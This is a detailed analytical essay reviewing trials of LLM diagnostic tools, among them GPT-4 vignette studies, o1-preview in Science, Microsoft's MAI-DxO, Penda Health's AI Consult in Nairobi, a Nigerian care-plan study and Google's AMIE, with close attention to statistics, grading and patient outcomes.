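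The 2023 result fits better with doctors making little use of GPT-4's answers than with over-reliance, which is unlikely to be the main explanation. Doctors who copied everything would have scored close to GPT-4's own 92%, unless their prompts had produced much worse answers.

Many people distrust advice from algorithms. Medical Economics describes "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override an algorithm even when one knows it is more accurate, as strongest among highly trained experts. But American doctors do sometimes act on GPT-4's advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 of them a video of a patient with chest discomfort, played by a white man for half of the doctors and a Black woman for the other half. The doctors answered four multiple-choice questions, received advice from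 GPT-4 and could then change their answers. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% for the male patient and from 63% to 80% for the female patient.

The study used a single case and had no group that revised its answers without GPT-4. Much of the gain came from one question, about where to send the patient, which only 12% of the doctors had answered correctly at first. The result is still evidence against the idea that doctors like those in the 2023 trial keep their first opinion regardless of the chatbot's advice. For two of the four questions, the doctors in this study read a prepared answer instead of writing a prompt, so they could not miss the advice.

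The 2023 trial shows much less about how doctors respond to bad advice. GPT-4 scored 92%, which left few errors for doctors to catch, so the fact that the chatbot group didn't do much worse is weak evidence that they would have noticed a serious mistake. To measure how often doctors accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice, the trial would have had to record each doctor's answer before they opened the chatbot and include more cases that GPT-4 got wrong. On the six vignettes it used, a course that taught doctors to accept whatever GPT-4 suggested would have looked like a success.

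## Newer models tested without a doctor

GPT-4's 92% on the six vignettes left little room for improvement, but a newer model soon scored higher. In September 2024, a month before the 2023 trial appeared in print, OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons through intermediate steps before answering. Several of the trial's researchers, including Adam Rodman and Jonathan Chen, helped test it on the same vignettes. They posted a preprint that December, and *Science* published the final version on 30 April 2026. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports a median diagnostic reasoning score of 97% for o1-preview, or about 18.5 points out of 19.

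In this study, o1-preview worked without a doctor, and the researchers compared its scores with those that doctors had earned in late 2023. After adjustment, o1-preview scored 20.2 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, −0.4 to 40.9; P = .055). GPT-4's smaller lead over the same doctors, about 16 points, was statistically significant.

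### Six answers and a very wide interval

The 2023 team ran GPT-4 three times on each vignette. Brodeur and colleagues ran o1-preview only once on each of six vignettes, so chance had more effect on the results. Their analysis again treats the model as a single participant.

The planning figures from the 2023 trial give an idea of how much doubt this creates. Ability varies between participants with a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. One participant's scores vary from case to case with a standard deviation of 16.2 × √0.85, or 14.9 points, which averaging over six answers reduces to 14.9/√6, or 6.1. Together these give a standard error of

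√(6.3² + 6.1²) ≈ 8.8 points

and a margin of about 17 points either way. The published margin is wider still, at about 21.

The interval overstates the uncertainty about how o1-preview did on these particular vignettes. Its scores hardly varied, with the middle half between 95% and 100%, but a standard mixed-effects model assumes that every participant's scores vary as much as a doctor's. The upper end of the interval is impossible, because adding it to the control group's median of 74% would put o1-preview at about 115%.

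Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1-preview on the five cases from the management trial. For the preprint, they collected one answer per case, and the model scored 49.0 points higher than doctors with conventional resources, with an interval from 31.7 to 66.3. For the *Science* version, they collected three per case. The lead barely changed, at 48.4 points, but the interval narrowed to between 38.3 and 58.5. The margin of error fell from 17.3 points to 10.1, by a factor of almost exactly √3, which is what would happen if the analysis counted three runs as three separate participants.

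By the same logic, three answers per diagnostic vignette would have cut the margin of error to about 12 points and made a 20-point lead clearly significant, without any change in the model. That would have slightly overstated the certainty, because three runs of one model share the same strengths and weaknesses. Still, o1-preview almost certainly scored higher than the doctors on these six vignettes, and the P value of .055 isn't evidence that they matched it. How it would do on six other vignettes remains uncertain.

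The grading was also less strict than in 2023, because the graders had no doctors' answers mixed in with the model's.

The vignettes are now close to useless for comparing models. The estimated difference between o1-preview and GPT-4 was 4.4 percentage points, with an interval from −19.0 to 27.7. GPT-4's median score was 92%, so even a perfect model could beat it by only 8 percentage points, or a point and a half on the grid. Brodeur and colleagues list these cases among the tests on which they found no robust improvement over earlier models.

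### How much credit for a long list

On the management cases, o1-preview had a median score of 89%. GPT-4 alone had scored 42%, doctors with GPT-4 41%, and doctors without it 34%. This was the largest gap between two models in the study, but allenlimd criticised these cases for rewarding long lists.

Longer answers may explain some of o1-preview's 41-point lead over GPT-4. Goh and colleagues found that doctors scored about 0.3 points higher for every 100 additional characters they wrote. At that rate, o1-preview would have needed about 14,000 more characters per case than GPT-4, or over 2,000 words, to account for the whole lead. That seems like too many, but a model that methodically names one item after another might gain points faster than the doctors did. Adjusting the models' scores for length would help settle the question.

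Another experiment in the same study gives some support to the objection. The researchers used 20 virtual patients from a teaching programme of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each presented in four stages, and scored the written reasoning on a ten-point scale that measures how well a doctor documents it. The numbers of perfect scores were:

| | Perfect scores |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 of 80 |
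| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 |
| Attendings | 28 of 80 |
| Residents | 16 of 72 |

For the same patients, the researchers also counted "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous diseases that a doctor should consider at the outset even if they are unlikely. o1-preview named a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly more than GPT-4, the attendings or the residents. Only 18 of the patients had such diagnoses, so the researchers could have missed a real advantage. The model had a very large lead on the scale that rewarded full documentation, but it is unclear whether it was better at identifying diseases that might kill the patient.

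Scores on the journal's clinicopathological conferences depend just as much on the credit given for near misses. Over 143 cases, o1-preview put the correct diagnosis first in 52% and somewhere on its list in 78.3%. Counting lists with a very close or potentially helpful suggestion raises the figure to 97.9%. The 52% is the most relevant figure for a doctor who has to commit to one disease, although a good list is useful to a doctor who knows how to narrow it down.

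Unlike the six vignettes, these conferences are published, so some may have been in o1-preview's training data. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing cases from before and after the training data's cutoff date. The model listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones (P = .59). The percentages imply that the later group had only 34 cases, so the six-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The comparison can therefore rule out a very large effect of memorization but not a moderate one.

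### Second opinions on emergency patients

For most of the cases in the study, clinicians had selected the relevant facts and often written them up for teaching. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that results on such cases may overstate how well models would do with the messy data of a real clinic. Their last experiment therefore used the unedited records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. The full version of o1 and two attending physicians each gave a second opinion on the diagnosis at three points in each patient's visit. Two other attendings graded the answers without knowing their source. The table gives the share of patients for whom the model and each physician identified the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

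| Point in the visit | o1 | First attending | Second attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients, nine more than the first attending and 13 more than the second. By admission, its lead over the first attending had shrunk to two patients. The researchers found significant differences at the first two points but not at the third.

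Two attendings are a small sample of the profession. At admission, the first was right about seven more patients than the second, a much larger gap than the one between the first attending and o1. A different pair might have done better than o1 at that stage, or trailed it by more.

The experiment also used only text, which probably handicaps doctors more than models. An emergency doctor can normally see how grey a patient looks and hear how breathless he is, but the two attendings in this experiment, like o1, had only what somebody else had typed. Brodeur and colleagues mention the missing visual and auditory information, and add that current models are weaker with images and sound than with text.

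Rodman told public radio that the model "works for making diagnoses in the real world" (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). The records were real, but nobody used o1's answers to treat a patient. In the paper, he and his co-authors more modestly call the experiment a proof of concept. They point out that emergency doctors mostly have to decide who can't wait, what to do immediately and whether to admit the patient. A doctor can make those decisions correctly without knowing the exact diagnosis, and can still send a patient home too soon after naming the right disease.

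The researchers toned down their claims before publication. The preprint had "superhuman performance" in its title and reported superhuman abilities in every experiment. The *Science* paper has a plainer title and states that LLMs "have eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning", a claim its results support better. The researchers also caution that newer models have overtaken o1-preview, and they expect those models to do at least as well.

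### Weak lists early in a case

Two weeks before the *Science* paper appeared, a study from Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group, seemed to point the other way. Arya Rao and colleagues tested 21 LLMs on cases that unfold in stages. The models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but much weaker at listing the possible diagnoses. The weaker result attracted attention and became the headline of HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026).

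Rao and colleagues designed a new measure, the PrIME-LLM score, to stop a good final diagnosis from hiding weaknesses elsewhere. It combines a model's accuracy in five areas of clinical reasoning, including differential diagnosis and the choice of tests. Each area is an axis on a chart, the model's five results form the corners of a polygon, and the score is the polygon's area. If the axes are evenly spaced and each result *r* runs from 0 to 1, the area as a share of the maximum is

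(r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5

A model that scores 0.9 in four areas and 0.4 in differential diagnosis gets an overall score of 0.63. A model that scores 0.8 in all five has the same average and gets 0.64. On this reading, unevenness lowers the overall score only slightly, so readers have to check the separate results to find a particular weakness.

Rao's finding can be reconciled with the emergency-room result. In the emergency room, o1 was also less accurate at the start, when it was right about 67% of patients, than at admission, when it was right about 82%. Both attendings were less accurate at the start too, and the first had a larger gap than o1. A model can do poorly at early diagnosis when scored against an answer key and still do better than a doctor with the same few facts. The model's own score matters more to a patient who has only the model to consult, while a hospital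 choosing between a model and an unaided doctor needs to compare the two.

The results might also differ because one team asked for a complete differential, which must include every disease a careful doctor would have considered, even those the patient turns out not to have. In the emergency-room experiment, an answer could earn full credit for containing the right disease, whatever else it left out.

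### A system that has to ask

In all these tests, someone else chose what the model would read. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published an evaluation of a Microsoft system that has to gather the facts itself. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health unit, explained why in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

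The system is called the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the preprint of the study, describe how the test works. They turned 304 of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s cases into step-by-step encounters. Each begins with two or three sentences, such as that a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding near a tonsil, and that antibiotics have not helped. The doctor or AI system can then do one of three things:

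- ask about the history or the physical examination
- order a specific test
- commit to a final diagnosis, which ends the case

A separate LLM, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and answers the questions. It gives only what a doctor could have learned from that question or test, and refuses vague requests such as "blood work". If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because answering "not available" would reveal that the request was not leading toward the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and flagged eight as possible problems, but none of the eight revealed the diagnosis.

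Another LLM then grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 means treatment would be largely the same as for the true disease, and counts as correct. The researchers also add up what the investigation would have cost, at $300 per visit plus each test's list price at a large American health system.

MAI-DxO has an ordinary LLM play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Another picks the tests that would best distinguish between those diagnoses. A third looks for evidence that would disprove the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the last checks that the requests are valid and the reasoning is consistent. After this debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or makes its diagnosis.

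This design meets some of the objections to earlier benchmarks. The system has to name one disease, so a long list earns nothing, and each unnecessary test adds to the bill. The preprint's figures, all from 2025, show what the cost measure adds:

| | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
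| MAI-DxO using o3, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3, the simulated panel of doctors cut the cost by about 70% and left accuracy almost unchanged. When the researchers raised the budget to nearly what o3 spent alone, accuracy rose by seven percentage points. Weaker models improved more, and the average gain across models was 11 points.

In the version that *Science* published, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the 304 cases correctly, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). A cheaper setting reached 81%. On a second set of more typical cases from emergency department records, it scored 80% and the doctors scored 47%. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), reports that, according to the study's data, much of the progress came from better underlying models, and the panel added to their gains. OpenAI's GPT-5 and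 GPT-5.5 did best among the models Microsoft tried, though OpenAI had already released newer ones by then.

Reports disagree about what Microsoft compared its system's costs with. 凤凰网 says the system cost a half or even a third as much as the doctors, while EconoTimes says it cost less than half as much as "comparison systems". In the 2025 figures, the large saving was over o3 used on its own, and the saving over doctors was about 19%. These savings are calculated from list prices for simulated tests, and no hospital has achieved them.

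### The doctors on the other side

The doctors in Microsoft's comparison were general physicians working alone. They solved 36% of the complex cases with textbooks and the internet, and 22% without them. That 14-point difference is close to the 16.5 points that internet search added in the RaDaR trial. MAI-DxO was a little over twice as accurate as the doctors were with textbooks and the internet, and almost four times as accurate as they were without. The first comparison is the fair one, since few doctors face a baffling patient without being able to look anything up.

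Even then, the comparison leaves out the specialist a general physician would normally call about such a patient. The journal publishes these cases because they are hard, and in a hospital they usually go to specialists or to a team from several fields. EconoTimes and 凤凰网 both note that Microsoft tested neither specialists nor teams. MAI-DxO could draw on every specialty at once, while each doctor had only her own. The 36% is a reasonable estimate of what a lone generalist can do with cases this hard, but it is weak evidence of what happens to the patients who have them.

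The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary practice. The doctors did better on them and MAI-DxO did slightly worse, so MAI-DxO's lead shrank from 47 percentage points to 33. The remaining lead is large, and the rarity of the diseases can't explain it.

Questioning the Gatekeeper also differs from questioning a real patient. It answers in clinical language from a file that clinicians have already organized, whereas a real patient may forget when the pain started or hide how much they drink. A doctor who is good at getting the truth out of a reluctant patient gains no advantage from that skill here.

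Testing on published cases also brings back the problem that a model may remember the answers from its training data. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, out of the system's development, partly because many had appeared after the models' training data ended. That protected the 2025 results reasonably well, but newer models such as GPT-5.5 may have been trained on those cases and their answers.

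Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and doctors will assess the same patients independently. Real people will replace the Gatekeeper, but as described, the study will again compare the system with doctors rather than test whether it helps them.

### What a better model could add for doctors

It is tempting to assume that if GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 1.6 points, a much better model would raise them by much more. A doctor's gain depends both on how far the model is ahead of her and on how much of that lead she manages to use:

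gain = model's lead × share of the lead that the doctor captures

In the 2023 trial, GPT-4's lead was 15.5 points, and the doctors who used it gained about a tenth of that. If they had gained the same share of o1-preview's 20.2-point lead, their scores on these cases would have risen by about 2 points, half a point more than with GPT-4. If they had instead kept GPT-4 and learned to use it better, gaining a little over half of its lead as the doctor-first group did in the workflow trial, their scores would have risen by nearly 9 points, far more than from switching models.

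The share of a model's lead that doctors capture is not constant, however. In the management trial, doctors captured about nine tenths of GPT-4's small lead. The same share of o1-preview's lead on those cases would be a gain of 43 points, more than doubling the doctors' own score. Few would expect such a gain, because a doctor with an hour for five cases would have to read and copy out nearly everything the model wrote. Better models may also change how doctors behave. A doctor who has often seen the model succeed may accept more of its good advice, but may also stop checking for the rare mistake.

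The model-alone scores also don't show how much a doctor could contribute, which depends on whether she and the model fail on the same patients. At triage in the emergency-room experiment, o1 diagnosed 51 of the 76 patients correctly and the first attending diagnosed 42. If o1 was right on every patient the attending got right, she could have added nothing to its diagnoses. If she was right on all 25 patients o1 got wrong, a pair that always chose the better of the two answers would have diagnosed everyone correctly. Both cases fit the totals, so such a pair would have diagnosed between 51 and 76 patients correctly, and only a patient-by-patient comparison could show the exact number.

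## Studies with real patients in working clinics

In a clinic, someone first has to question and examine the patient and decide what to write down. The vignette trials left out these steps. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She says she would ordinarily have missed the problem and sent the child home, and she credits an AI tool that double-checks her work. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The tool reads only what the clinician types, so it depended on Njeri listening to the chest and recording what she heard.

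Real patients may also want to discuss something other than the recorded reason for their visit. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had to exclude two of 114 patients at a Boston clinic because of this. One had a pregnancy-related concern and the other had a mental health concern.

A vignette also cannot show what happens to the patient afterwards. Graders can check an answer against the agreed diagnosis, but many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician decides, and others stay ill despite a correct diagnosis.

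### AI Consult in Nairobi

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied Njeri's tool, AI Consult, at 15 clinics run by the Kenyan company Penda Health. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship, rather than a doctor. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinical officers in each clinic access to the tool, so 57 had it and 49 did not. The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579.

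AI Consult runs on GPT-4o. Whenever a clinician finishes a field such as the notes, the diagnosis or the medications, the software automatically sends the record so far to the model. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that she can open or ignore. A red alert pops up, and she has to acknowledge it before continuing, though she can leave her plan unchanged. Penda decided against running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, because by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

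To count errors, 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. Of these physicians, 29 were from Kenya, and none knew that the study involved an AI tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main period, which began on 1 March. Its error rates are approximate and derived from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
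|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement usually hides a real difference, so it is unlikely to explain the gain. A bigger problem is that the raters saw only what clinicians had written, and clinicians wrote more with AI Consult. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. As with the 2023 grid, writing more could improve the ratings by itself. Errors fell most in history-taking, where the amount written matters most. Fuller notes explain the fall in diagnostic errors less obviously, but they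 can make the same diagnosis look better supported.

Penda also called patients eight days after their visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better (P = .23). Fewer than 40% answered, so the calls could easily have missed a difference. The researchers checked how many patients sought care elsewhere, but this seems to measure satisfaction as much as health. Of the patients whose clinicians prescribed inappropriate medicines, 7.9% went elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones.

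Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, including one about a death in each group. In both cases the model had issued red alerts. The software hid the alerts from the clinician in the control group, as the study design required, and it is unclear whether the clinician in the AI group saw the alerts in the other case. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

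Penda developed AI Consult with the supplier of its records software. OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyze and report the results, and chose the physicians who rated the visits.

### Patients followed for two weeks

In a second trial at Penda, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. *Nature Medicine* published the results on 26 June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The main outcome was the patients' health, measured by treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failure covered returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians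 judged the reported events without knowing which group the patients were in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with AI Consult, but not significantly (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08, P = .13).

The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, so the adjustment changed the direction of the result. Adjusting was justified because the groups were very uneven within clinics. One clinic contributed 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, and another contributed 401 control patients and 1,088 AI patients. But the apparent benefit depends on the adjustment and is still not significant after it, so it is weak evidence that patients did better.

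The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. Over Penda's 400,000 yearly visits, five fewer per 1,000 would mean 2,000 failures avoided, well worth the model's cost of about four cents a patient. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a much larger effect, a halving of the failure rate from 2% to 1%. They estimate that a trial to detect modest effects on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would need more than 100,000 patients.

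The control group may also have been better than clinicians who had never used the tool. This trial began at the same company four days after the previous study ended, and some of its control clinicians had probably used AI Consult until then. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians learned from the tool. The share of visits that triggered a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35%. If clinicians retained what they learned, the gap between the groups would have been smaller.

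Reviewers again rated the notes higher when clinicians had AI. In a review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with AI Consult had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis (interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times the odds for the treatment plan (interval 1.25 to 2.34). NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a news release from a research centre involved in the trial, bases its headline on this kind of result. But the software let clinicians copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the reviewers may partly have been rating GPT-4o's writing.

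When Agweyu and colleagues examined particular decisions, they found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, and the odds ratio for correct antibiotic use had a wide interval, from 0.48 to 1.55. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient (interval 4 to 25 cents), but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

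The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. *IyàwóBench* (2026), a Nigerian benchmark, cites a less favourable evaluation of an LLM system, apparently AI Consult, in 16 Kenyan clinics, in which 7.8% of recommendations on managing patients were actively harmful. Bad advice does no harm if the clinician rejects it. The panel linked none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events to AI Consult, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

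The Gates Foundation funded this trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research, and two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

### Reviewers who had met the patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether better-looking notes mean better care. The study enrolled 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. Each patient first saw one of 21 community health workers, who wrote a care plan, received an LLM's comments on it and then wrote a revised plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the patient independently, and afterwards rated both plans without being told which was which. Because every patient provided a comparison with and without AI, the health workers did not need to be divided into groups.

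The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they said the LLM had helped them give better care. But the physicians saw little difference between the original and revised plans. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and that share was 0.9 percentage points lower after the LLM's comments, with an interval from about 4 points lower to 2 higher. The revised plans left out slightly fewer necessary medicines but included more tests that the physicians thought useless.

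Academic physicians then reviewed the notes for 59 of these patients, chosen because the treating physicians had seen serious problems in the original plan or a large change between the two plans. Based on the academic physicians' ratings, the LLM reduced the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points (interval about 7 to 24). Based on the treating physicians' ratings of the same 59 patients, the reduction was only 3.6 points (interval from a 13-point reduction to a 6-point increase).

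The disagreement was mainly over patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics, who had more training, may have better appreciated the long-term risks. Alternatively, the treating physicians may have known which patients were unlikely to keep up a more aggressive treatment. By a rough calculation, the 12-point gap between the two sets of ratings has a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance could also explain it.

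Laboratory tests are less open to interpretation. The researchers tested patients for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia if they had suitable symptoms, whether or not anybody had ordered the test. Because of the LLM, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions, and missed as many real cases as before. The LLM's advice could not have affected patients' health in this study, because nobody used it to treat them. The Gates Foundation and the World Bank paid for the study.

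### AMIE before the appointment

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews the patient instead of checking a clinician's notes. Brodeur, who also led the tests of o1-preview, tried it with colleagues at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care practice between April and November 2025. One hundred patients typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days before an urgent appointment, and AMIE suggested possible diagnoses. The clinic sent the transcript, a summary and the list of diagnoses to each patient's doctor or nurse practitioner. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

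A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for safety. With only 100 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be about 3%. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 88 of 98 patients (90%, interval about 84 to 96), and its first suggestion was right for 56%. Three internists worked out the final diagnoses from the patients' charts eight weeks later, without seeing AMIE's answers. But the clinicians who wrote those charts had received AMIE's list, and for 52 patients no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so AMIE may have influenced some of the diagnoses used to judge it. That influence probably explains little of the 90%, because AMIE's accuracy was only a little lower for patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

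Blinded evaluators saw no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians', and they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value. AMIE had done better in simulations. In an earlier study with actors as patients, listed in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, its first diagnosis was right in 78% of cases and the doctors' in 66%. But those doctors had to use an unfamiliar text chat, while clinicians at the Boston clinic could examine the patient and read the medical record and AMIE's transcript. The restrictions on the doctors may explain much of AMIE's lead in the simulated study.

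Brodeur and colleagues had no control group, so they could not measure whether AMIE improved care or health. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a trial to compare AI with standard practice among patients of Included Health, an American telehealth provider. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes that trial as ongoing.

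There is less evidence from hospitals. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes a pilot in an emergency department, where the system ran safely but clinicians used it less and less over four weeks. A registry entry from the MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup, *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes*, sets out a randomized trial with 1,000 intensive-care patients in the United States. The trial's primary outcome is a combined count of medical errors, so it too may find fewer errors without showing that patients do better.

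### Whether unasked advice made the difference

Doctors in the 2023 trial had to open a chat window, decide what to ask and enter the facts. AI Consult already had access to the record and showed an alert only when the model detected a possible mistake. This difference may explain why the tool reduced errors in Nairobi while ChatGPT Plus barely raised the American doctors' scores, but that is unproven.

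Penda's experience gives the idea some support. In the first version of AI Consult, from 2024, clinicians had to click a button for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The automatic version checked every visit, but Penda never compared the two versions' effects on errors. Failure to open the tool also can't explain much of the 2023 result, because all 22 doctors with surviving transcripts used the chatbot. Automatic advice might still have helped them, because they wouldn't have had to write a good prompt.

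Automatic alerts alone were not enough. In the first month of the 2025 study, clinicians who could see the red alerts left them unresolved almost as often as the control group, whose alerts were hidden. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the control group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month (interval −3.0 to 11.1) and 12.7% afterwards.

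Korom and colleagues credit this coaching with much of the improvement, but Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month. The difference between the two periods is also uncertain. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals gives a P value of about .07 for treatment errors and .18 for diagnostic errors.

In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, alerts appeared automatically, but clinicians had no extra incentives to follow them. They followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the 1,000 red alerts the panel reviewed, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 72% of their decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. The health workers in Nigeria also received comments on every patient without writing a prompt. They adopted about a third of the recommendations, but were barely better than chance at picking the ones that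 brought their plans closer to the physician's.

None of these studies gave some clinicians automatic alerts and others a chat window with the same model, so the evidence does not establish that the Nairobi clinicians did better because they received advice they hadn't asked for. They also had less training than the American doctors and more errors to correct, and the Nairobi researchers measured errors in notes instead of points on a grid.
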